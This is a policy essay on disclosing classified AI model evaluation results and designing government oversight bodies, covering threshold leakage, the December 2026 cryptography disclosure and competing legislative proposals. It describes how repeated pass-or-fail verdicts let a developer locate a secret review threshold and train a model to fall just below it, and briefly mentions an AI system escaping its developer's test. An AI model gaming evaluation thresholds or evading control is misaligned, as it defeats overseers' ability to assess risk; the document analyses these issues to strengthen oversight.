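Anthropic has published embarrassing information about itself. Its August report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Publishing this while the filters were off might have helped someone misuse the models, but by August it mostly just damaged the company's reputation somewhat.

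Some information is both valuable and embarrassing, and a company that decides alone what to withhold will be tempted to cite only the value. An outside reviewer who reads both the redacted and unredacted versions can limit this. For its November review, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR had made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers of such a statement still can't see the redacted evidence, but they know whether something important is missing.

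Reviewers like METR depend on the company's permission, although the terms have improved. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could presumably withdraw that access if it disliked the results.

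A government office could make the distinction part of its agreements with developers by requiring a company to say, for each passage it wants withheld, who could exploit the information and when the risk will end. Nuclear secrecy rules already bar officials from classifying information as Restricted Data to prevent embarrassment. Exemption 4 contains no such ban, so under current law an agency can end up protecting a company's reputation more than it is allowed to protect its own.

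## Who can be told what a classified test found?

METR could tell the public that Anthropic had left out something important without revealing what it was. Officials who run a classified test also have to inform several audiences without revealing the classified details. Most people who need to act on the result can't legally read it. Engineers have to repair the model, Congress has to judge whether the testing works, and hospitals and banks may have to protect their computers. Unless they have a clearance and a need-to-know, they depend on whatever version officials are willing to write for them.

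### Ways of passing on a finding

| Method | What the audience gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared liaison staff | The finding itself, for a few people | They can't explain it to their colleagues |
| Unclassified summary | The general problem and how serious it is | Readers can't check that it is fair |
| Pass-or-fail verdict | Whether action is needed | It gives no cause, and repeated verdicts reveal the threshold |
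| Delayed release | Most or all of the finding, later | It may arrive after the decisions it could have informed |
| Declassification | The finding itself, for everyone | Nobody can take it back |

The unclassified summary is the most flexible of these. In the invented test described earlier, a model correctly answered 31 of 50 Secret questions about weapon design. An official might be able to tell the developer that, with its safeguards removed, the model gave better help than public sources on at least one stage of weapon development, and that the safeguards blocked most but not all requests. The developer would then know to strengthen the safeguards and guard the weights closely, but not which knowledge to remove from the model.

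Vague wording can make a summary useless. If officials report "moderate concern", one company may delay a release while another goes ahead. US intelligence analysts follow a published standard in which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and an AI office could define its own terms in the same way before it starts testing. Someone with clearance who didn't write the summary should also compare it with the full finding, because the author may have removed so much that the rest is misleading.

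### The developer's engineers

The engineers who have to fix the model need more detail than anyone else, but few of them have clearances. When NIST announced CAISI's May 2026 testing agreements, it didn't explain how a classified result would reach them.

In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who aren't otherwise eligible to see it, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. The information remains classified. Officials could use this power if a released model were helping with an attack, but not to disclose Restricted Data, because the order doesn't override the Atomic Energy Act.

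Temporary clearances are another option. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances so it could tell them who was attacking their websites. That worked because the executives mainly needed to understand the threat, but an engineer who has to retrain a model needs to discuss the problem with colleagues for weeks.

A company could instead employ a few permanent liaison staff with clearances. They could read the result and direct the repair, but their instructions might reveal the secret. If a liaison told engineers to remove every paper on one obscure metal alloy from the training data, the engineers would guess that the alloy mattered. The liaison could hide the alloy in a list of 20 topics to remove, but that would make the model worse at the other 19.

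Flaws in a model's safeguards are easier to share than findings about dangerous information the model has learned. A jailbreak often works on many subjects, so testers who discover one while asking about nuclear weapons could try it on an unclassified subject that the model is supposed to refuse, such as how to pick a particular lock. If it works there too, they may be able to give the engineers that transcript instead. A classification officer would need to check that the jailbreak itself revealed nothing classified. This approach wouldn't help if the problem were the information the model had learned.

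Foreign engineers are usually ineligible for a clearance, and they also face export restrictions. US export rules can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Separate Energy Department rules cover unclassified nuclear technology. So a company may need to check these rules before it circulates even an unclassified summary to its whole safety team.

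### What repeated verdicts reveal

A series of pass-or-fail verdicts can reveal a secret threshold, even though a verdict seems the safest thing to tell a developer. In an example with invented numbers, models score from 0 to 100 on a hacking test, and the government reviews any model scoring 70 or more. The developer doesn't know the threshold, but it can score its own versions on the same scale. Each time, it submits a version from the middle of the range where the threshold could still be.

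| Submission | Developer's score | Verdict | Where the threshold must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Not covered | 50 to 100 |
| 2 | 75 | Covered | 50 to 75 |
| 3 | 62.5 | Not covered | 62.5 to 75 |
| 4 | 68.8 | Not covered | 68.8 to 75 |
| 5 | 71.9 | Covered | 68.8 to 71.9 |

Each verdict halves the range, so *n* verdicts leave 100 ÷ 2ⁿ points. Five verdicts leave about three points, and ten would leave about a tenth of a point. The developer could then train a model to score 68 and avoid a review.

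The calculation assumes that:

- the threshold is a single number that doesn't change
- the developer's scores exactly match the government's
- the developer can produce a version with any score it wants
- the developer can submit as many versions as it likes.

The assumption about matching scores is the least realistic, because the real questions are secret. A developer would have to use a public hacking test and hope that the results were similar. Suppose the official score differs from the developer's by a random error with a standard deviation of five points. The first verdict would almost certainly still be right, because 50 is far from 70. But the fourth would be misleading about 40% of the time and the fifth about 35%. The developer would finish with the correct three-point range only about 30% of the time, and wouldn't know whether it had. It could improve its odds by submitting many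 similar versions, but the search would take longer.

Limiting submissions protects the threshold better. If the developer gets one verdict per release and releases a model every three months, its fifth verdict comes a year after its first, and officials may have moved the threshold by then. The developer also can't choose its scores freely, because customers expect each model to be better than the last. If four successive models scored 45, 55, 64 and 73, and only the last was covered, the developer would know only that the threshold was somewhere between 64 and 73. Several developers could narrow that range faster by comparing verdicts. If the verdicts were public, an outsider could do the same by testing the released models.

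Governments have used yes-or-no answers to pass on secrets deliberately. In the 1970s, US law prevented American scientists from giving France nuclear weapon designs, so they listened to French scientists describe their plans and indicated whether the work was on the right track. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the practice, known as "negative guidance", in 1989.

More useful feedback also leaks more information. If testers report a separate verdict for each of ten topics, the developer gets ten answers from one submission. Officials should therefore give detailed feedback mainly on safeguards, where it helps engineers most, and allow only one verdict on a model's abilities for each version the developer intends to release.

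### Congress and its auditors

Members of Congress don't need clearances, because they have access to classified information by virtue of their office. Their staff do, and in practice agencies still decide who has a need to know. The committees that oversee the NSA have secure rooms and staff who are used to handling classified information. The committees that oversee the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, deal mostly with unclassified business and may have fewer people who can read a classified test report.

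To decide whether to change the law, Congress needs to know how often tests find serious problems, whether companies fix them, and whether officials have overruled their own testers. It rarely needs the test questions. An unclassified report with a classified annex would give Congress that information. The five senators who wrote to the administration about the June interventions asked for a reply in that form.

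Telling only Congress has a limited effect, because its members can't tell voters what they have learned. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. Wyden couldn't describe the interpretation, and most people learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents two years later. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can punish them for revealing secrets.

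GAO auditors could read a sample of full test results and tell the public whether the official summaries were fair, without revealing any answers. The GAO has cleared staff and regularly publishes unclassified versions of its classified reports. It can sue most agencies that refuse it records, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. This exception could matter because the NSA's director has the final say on which models are covered.

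### State regulators

States have started to regulate advanced AI without regular access to classified federal information. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Developers may redact what they publish to protect national security. The state might therefore never learn that a classified federal test had found a developer's safeguards weak, even if the developer had publicly described them as strong.

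A 2010 executive order lets federal agencies sponsor clearances for state officials, normally up to Secret. A governor can see classified information without a background investigation after signing a nondisclosure agreement, but can't extend that access to anyone else. Many states also have secure rooms in their "fusion centers", offices where state and federal officials share information about threats. These arrangements don't cover Restricted Data.

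Even a state regulator who read the result would struggle to use it in court, because the federal law on handling classified evidence in criminal cases doesn't apply in state courts. It would be more practical for federal officials to tell the regulator what to ask for. For example, they could suggest that California request a developer's own tests of its nuclear classifier. The regulator could then use the company's unclassified evidence in court.

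### Allied governments

Britain has better access to US nuclear secrets than any other country, under an agreement the two governments signed on July 3, 1958. They had worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of the sharing. Britain then built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. In 1958 Congress allowed the president to share weapon design information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own weapons, a condition written with Britain in mind.

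The agreement, usually called the Mutual Defence Agreement, lets the two countries exchange classified nuclear information for particular purposes, including planning defenses, training military personnel, assessing what potential enemies could do with nuclear weapons, and improving each other's weapon designs. The country that supplies the information must be satisfied that sharing it won't create an unreasonable risk to its own security. The recipient can't pass it to another country without permission. Part of the agreement used to expire unless the governments renewed it, but a 2024 amendment made the whole agreement permanent.

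The agreement wasn't written with commercial AI models in mind. A test of whether a model could help a hostile state build a bomb probably fits best under the agreement's category of assessing potential enemies, but officials on both sides would have to agree. The exchanges also run between defense ministries and weapons laboratories, so British weapons scientists might receive the result of an NNSA test, but that wouldn't entitle a British AI tester to read it.

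Those testers work at the AI Security Institute, which belongs to Britain's science and technology department. The institute isn't a regulator and relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Most of its advertised jobs have required only basic vetting, though some have required more. British clearances depend less on citizenship than American ones, so the institute can use skilled foreigners who couldn't work on a classified test in the US. An American partner could still refuse to share its secrets with them.

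The institute and CAISI have mostly worked together on unclassified tests. In April 2024 they agreed to develop tests together and exchange staff, and later that year they published joint assessments of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to a letter from Khanna published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST posted that assessment on its website about a month after officials reportedly halted CAISI's own reports.

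In a joint unclassified test, both institutes can see the questions, argue about the grading and publish the result. In a nuclear test, the British institute could probably expect no more than Anthropic gets, which is a conclusion from somebody with access. That might be enough to decide whether Britain should run further tests. But two countries' conclusions aren't independent if both rely on the same secret questions.

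The European Union is in a weaker position. It has had an agreement with the United States on protecting classified information since 2007, so European officials could legally receive some national security information. But the EU has no counterpart to the 1958 agreement, and the US agreement with Europe on civil nuclear cooperation doesn't allow transfers of Restricted Data. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's own documents, but not an American agency's assessment of the same model.

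### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

The public usually learns of a secret finding last, and often only in outline. This happened in December 2026 with weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies ran these tests themselves, but officials then had to decide whom to tell, as they would after a classified government test.

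Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses first. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had reported them "promptly" and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers. Both planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

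US officials had publicly revealed the discoveries' existence three days earlier. In a joint statement, the NSA, the national cyber director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The two messages are compatible because replacing cryptography takes years, but people who read both could easily conclude that officials were hiding an emergency.

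*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through secret channels. On December 3 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". He added that the public did not need to worry about their bank accounts and would get the necessary changes through automatic updates. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

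Some companies also knew more than their customers. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, was among those briefed. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in a post that "we can't give you all the details yet" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main systems that protect web traffic.

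This advice was useful because the remedy was the same whichever system had the flaw, so an operator could start moving to post-quantum cryptography without knowing how the attack worked. But an operator with a thousand systems and a small staff also needs to know which to replace first, and the official statements gave little help with that. A warning about an AI model's nuclear knowledge would rarely be even this easy to act on.

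Outsiders tried to work out the rest. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the discovery might be a way to attack widely used elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one of these curves was "broken", though he noted that cryptographers use the word more loosely than most people. Neither account was confirmed. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports fears online that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

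Soghoian argued that panic could lead organizations to replace their cryptography too quickly and cause outages. He wanted officials to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and he wanted NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government. NIST sets civilian cryptography standards, but its only statement, on December 3, named no algorithms and did not appear to address the secret findings. An advantage of openness is that outside experts can check the results. They could not check the secret findings, but within days of Anthropic publishing its separate research on post-quantum cryptography on November 30, they had judged that it did not threaten cryptography in use.

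Officials had a good reason to withhold the method, since anyone who had it could try to use it. It is less clear whether they should have withheld the algorithm's name. Knowing which algorithm was weak would help a rival with a powerful model search for the flaw, and AI systems can now search very quickly. But if Valsorda's inference was right, a foreign intelligence agency could have made it too. In that case, the secrecy mainly kept the name from ordinary operators, who had the most use for it.

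The legal basis for the silence is also unclear. No statute makes cryptographic discoveries secret from the start. The government can classify its own assessment of a company's finding, but it has more difficulty classifying the company's work without a contract or some other government control. The companies appear to have cooperated voluntarily.

*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post, cited two unnamed people who said the NSA was considering requiring clearances for sensitive AI cryptography research and a first look at important findings. They said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such work at the agency's request. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". On December 8, Barrett (2026) reported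 in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency denied it was slowing AI.

If researchers needed clearances to do the research, the experts best able to explain a finding would be legally barred from discussing it. Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had already promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. Officials could reduce this problem by agreeing with the experts at the start on a public statement, including which algorithms to replace first.

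Officials could also set a date or event for releasing more information. Software researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, but replacing cryptography across the internet would take far longer. Officials could instead name the affected algorithms once the most important systems had moved to the new standards. The method might have to stay secret for much longer, because the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and new cryptography can't protect messages that someone has already copied.

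## Which body should hold the access?

The NSA helped decide what the public heard about the cryptographic weaknesses, and its director has the final say in the government's review of AI models' hacking abilities. Other bodies could do this work. Two senators want the Energy Department to test advanced AI. Other members of Congress would give the Commerce Department more power and have private evaluators do much of the checking. The Federation of American Scientists wants government-funded research centers to check models before the NSA decides.

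None of these proposals has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse.

### An Energy Department program

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. A developer that refused, or released a system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

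This power is limited, because a developer could release its system once it had joined the program and supplied what the department asked for, even if the system did badly. The department would recommend safety measures and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill calls for "standardized and classified testing" and, where feasible, classified assessments by independent third parties. It doesn't limit secrecy to subjects that need it, since the harms it lists include damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets as well as weapons and loss of control over AI. Classifying a study of AI's effect on jobs would protect very little and stop most economists from checking it.

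The department would give each developer a formal report, but the bill doesn't explain how engineers without clearances could read a classified one. The bill also doesn't require a public report or set rules for protecting the weights and training data that companies would have to hand over.

### A Commerce Department office

The Commerce Department already has CAISI, which relies on voluntary agreements. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created a Commerce office to review the most advanced models for biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

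In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that CAISI would also study and mitigate national security risks. The Commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, so CAISI would not be independent of the department.

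In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, but it leaves out CAISI's funding and the hiring powers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action by early September beyond referral to two House committees.

The bill would give its strongest power to the Commerce secretary, who could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Help with a weapon counts only if that help isn't publicly available. A model that repeated a leaked nuclear secret might therefore fall outside the definition, even though the secret was still classified.

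The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a renewable final order for 90 days. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send Congress every order within three days. Congress could also receive a classified annex.

That annex is the bill's only provision on classified information, and the lack of any other would cause trouble at a hearing. A developer that challenged a provisional order would be entitled to "all information on which the Secretary relied". If the Secretary had relied on an NNSA test, the bill would entitle the developer's lawyers to Restricted Data that the Atomic Energy Act forbids them to see without clearances. Congress could fix this by copying the NRC's rule on unclassified statements.

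The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might prevent a repeat of the sudden export controls in June. But a developer could argue that the provision also prevents the attorney general from using the Atomic Energy Act to stop a model from revealing weapon designs. The government would presumably reply that such a case is about secrecy rather than imminent catastrophe, but Congress could settle the point by adding a sentence to the bill.

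### Review led by the NSA

In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren and Nguyen give a qualified defense of the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409. Ferren thinks the order may help defenders in the short term, but warns that other models could soon match the abilities of those under review. Nguyen argues that AI companies lack the experience to judge which national security risks matter, while security agencies lack the technical depth to recognize which threats are new. The two could correct these weaknesses by working together. But Nguyen doubts that a classified benchmark can keep up with models that change every few months.

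The NSA also has more capacity than the civilian agencies that share the work. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI. The NSA largely escaped steep cuts, although the administration purged its leadership in 2025.

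The order covers only hacking. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collected proposals from colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The proposals would extend reviews to other weapons, automated AI research, and models that companies keep for their own use. Theo Bearman, one of the colleagues, warns that government testers may not keep pace without outside evaluators, who have no apparent role in the order. O'Brien recommends a reserve of experts who get security clearances before an emergency.

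### Federally funded research centers

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centers as assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centers for government sponsors. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

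These centers already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. They don't depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services that an outside assessor has examined. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another step would take time, which could be a problem in a 30-day review.

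The centers would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already sponsors several. The centers would probably be good at finding technical errors, but one that hoped to keep its funding might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold was badly chosen. Letting CAISI commission some of the assessments would help.

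### Private evaluators

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would report to the developer and the department at least every six months. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the department could review redactions that seemed excessive.

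The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) supported the earlier draft, arguing that private evaluators are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Representative Erin Houchin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test as the kind of incident that should not stay "behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

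The bill doesn't require evaluators to have clearances. An evaluator could hire a specialist firm with clearances to handle nuclear tests, but one of the evaluator's own officials would have to certify that the whole report was accurate and omitted nothing important. That official couldn't honestly certify nuclear results they weren't allowed to read. Evaluators would be more useful for judging a company's safety procedures, monitoring and safeguards, which are the bill's main concern and rarely involve government secrets.

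Anthropic has circulated a weaker version of this design. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

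Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's. Hashim does say the draft has better rules on companies' own security than the FRONTIER Act.

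A court would offer some protection against arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic has reason to want that protection after June. But the draft may not cover nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) lists three dangers that could justify blocking a model: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control. If that list is complete, an NNSA finding that a model could help design a nuclear bomb wouldn't be grounds for blocking it under the law.

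Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" but agreed to revise the draft after the criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The designs compared

| Design | Cleared staff and premises | AI expertise | Conflicting missions | Duty to publish | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department program | Yes, including for nuclear weapons | Strong in the national laboratories | Builds and promotes AI | None; reports go to developers and Congress | Can compel testing but can't block a model that does badly |
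| Commerce Department office | Depends on other agencies for nuclear secrets | Strong; CAISI has tested dozens of models | Promotes industry and controls exports | Final emergency orders, under the FRONTIER Act | Could suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act; CAISI now relies on agreements |
| NSA-led review | Yes | Strong on hacking | Breaks into foreign computers | None | Decides which models are covered, in a voluntary system |
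| Federally funded research centers | Yes, at the proposed centers | Strong on AI and cybersecurity | Some depend on Defense Department money | None for test results | None; agencies decide |
| Private evaluators | No requirement | Varies by firm | Developers pay them | Developers publish redacted reports, under the FRONTIER Act | None; they report dangers to the Commerce Department |

The bodies best able to run secret tests have the weakest duties to publish, partly because of the work they do. An intelligence agency that published freely could not do its job well. Giving the duty to publish to a different body might therefore achieve more than imposing it on an agency like this.

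### Conflicting missions

The Energy Department builds AI systems for science, works with AI companies, and has offered federal land for data centers. It might therefore hesitate to publicize a serious problem with a partner's model. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 over a similar conflict of interest.

The department's defenders could answer that the NNSA is somewhat independent of the rest of the department, and that its weapons scientists gain nothing from an AI company's sales. Keeping nuclear secrets from spreading is also one of their main jobs. This is a good answer for testing AI models for nuclear risks, but a weaker one for the Hawley–Blumenthal program, which would have the whole department judge AI's effects on competition and employment while also promoting AI.

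The NSA's conflict is more direct, because the agency has its own uses for the models it reviews. If a review revealed a flaw in widely used software, the NSA might want to exploit it before anyone fixed it. The agency might also prefer a longer delay before the public got the model. Ferren doesn't name the NSA but notes that the Pentagon is pursuing AI-assisted offensive cyber operations.

Some developers may also distrust the NSA because it is part of the Defense Department. In February 2026 the department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power.

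The NSA's supporters can reply that it also defends government networks, and that people whose job is breaking into computers know which abilities are dangerous. Its use of software flaws is also subject to a check. Under a policy published in 2017, officials from several agencies, including Commerce, weigh whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. A similar panel could decide which models to review, but under the current order other officials only advise the NSA's director.

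The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, so it might be too lenient with AI companies. It also runs the export controls that forced Anthropic's models offline in June. Companies may therefore fear that it will go easy on a rival and that officials will use what CAISI learns against them.

The department's best reply is that CAISI's parent, NIST, has long measured things and set standards without punishing anyone. That helps explain why companies share so much with CAISI. The FRONTIER Act would also require written reasons for emergency orders and let developers challenge the orders in court.

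But these protections apply only when the secretary acts. If an evaluator reported an imminent danger and the secretary did nothing, the bill wouldn't require the secretary to explain why to Congress or the public. This gap would matter most if the department were too close to industry. Congress could close it by requiring the secretary to answer every such report in writing.

Political pressure can affect any of these agencies. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, helped persuade Trump to hold back the May version of the order, then dropped his opposition after officials shortened the review. The Center also notes that Congress could create and fund an independent testing authority. A new authority would not promote products or break into foreign computers, but it would start without nuclear secrets and with few people cleared to see them,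 so it would have to rely on another agency's tests for years.

### Splitting the test from the decision

A civilian office can rely on another agency's tests without letting that agency make the decision. For nuclear risks, CAISI or a new authority could decide and publish, while the NNSA ran the secret tests. Here is one way it could work:

1. The civilian office publishes rules on which models need a test, how long it may take and what can follow.
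2. The NNSA writes the questions and tests the model in a secure facility.
3. By a fixed deadline, the NNSA reports how much the model helps at each broad stage of weapon development, how confident the testers are, and whether the safeguards worked. Classification officers approve the form of this report in advance.
4. The civilian office considers the report alongside its own unclassified tests and the developer's response.
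5. The civilian office publishes its decision and its reasons, with as few redactions as possible.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a different split, in which outside centers do the assessment and the cleared agencies decide. That would improve the testing, but those agencies have no duty to explain their decisions. If a civilian office decided instead, people would know which official to question about a release, and that official would not have to work in intelligence or weapons design.

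The civilian office would need the legal power to act on what it learned. The FRONTIER Act comes close to providing this. If Congress fixed the rule on sharing evidence, the Commerce secretary could base an order on another agency's test. The office would also need a right to the NNSA's findings and deadlines for receiving them. Otherwise it could end up waiting for answers, as the Safety Board did.

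The split could also let both agencies avoid blame. After a disaster, the NNSA might say that it had only run the test, and the civilian office might say that it had only followed the NNSA's advice. To prevent this, the office should have to say publicly whether it accepted the NNSA's advice. If it released a model against that advice, it should send Congress the full reasons, in a classified annex if necessary.

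Testers need fewer secrets to evaluate hacking, so the civilian office could do most of that testing itself and turn to the NSA for the rest. Private evaluators could check the company's safeguards and monitoring.

### Can the decider check results it can't see?

If an office accepted whatever the NNSA reported, the NNSA would in effect be making the decision. But the office can check a lot without reading any secrets, because it controls which models the testers receive.

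The simplest check is to submit the same model twice under different names. Suppose the secret test has 50 questions and the model has a 62% chance of answering each one correctly. Two properly graded runs of the same test would differ by ten or more correct answers only about 5% of the time, and by 15 or more about 0.3% of the time. If the first run produced 31 correct answers and the second produced 46, the office would have good reason to suspect careless grading or a change in the test. It would need only the size of the gap, which might be easier to declassify than the scores.

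The office could also slip in models that are too weak to help anyone build a weapon, to see whether the testers wrongly call any of them dangerous. It would need many such checks, because even if the testers judged 20 weak models correctly, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Finding out whether the testers miss real dangers is harder, because the office would need a model it knew to be dangerous. One weapons laboratory could secretly train a model on correct answers and another could test it, while an official at the civilian office kept the list of which model was which. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls for "blind model evaluations", which could include exercises like this. But testers might recognize a well-known model by its style, and they could take more care when they suspected a check.

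None of this would show whether the questions were good. A test could give the same score every time and still omit the stage of weapon design where an attacker most needs help. Someone working for the decider has to read the questions and some of the answers.

Three or four advisers with Q clearances would be enough, so the whole office wouldn't need to be cleared. They could visit an NNSA laboratory, read a sample of the transcripts, and tell the head of the office whether the official finding was fair. The head could also get a clearance and read the evidence before making a difficult decision. The advisers should work for the civilian office and not be on loan from the NNSA, because advisers on loan might have to criticize people they would soon be working for again.
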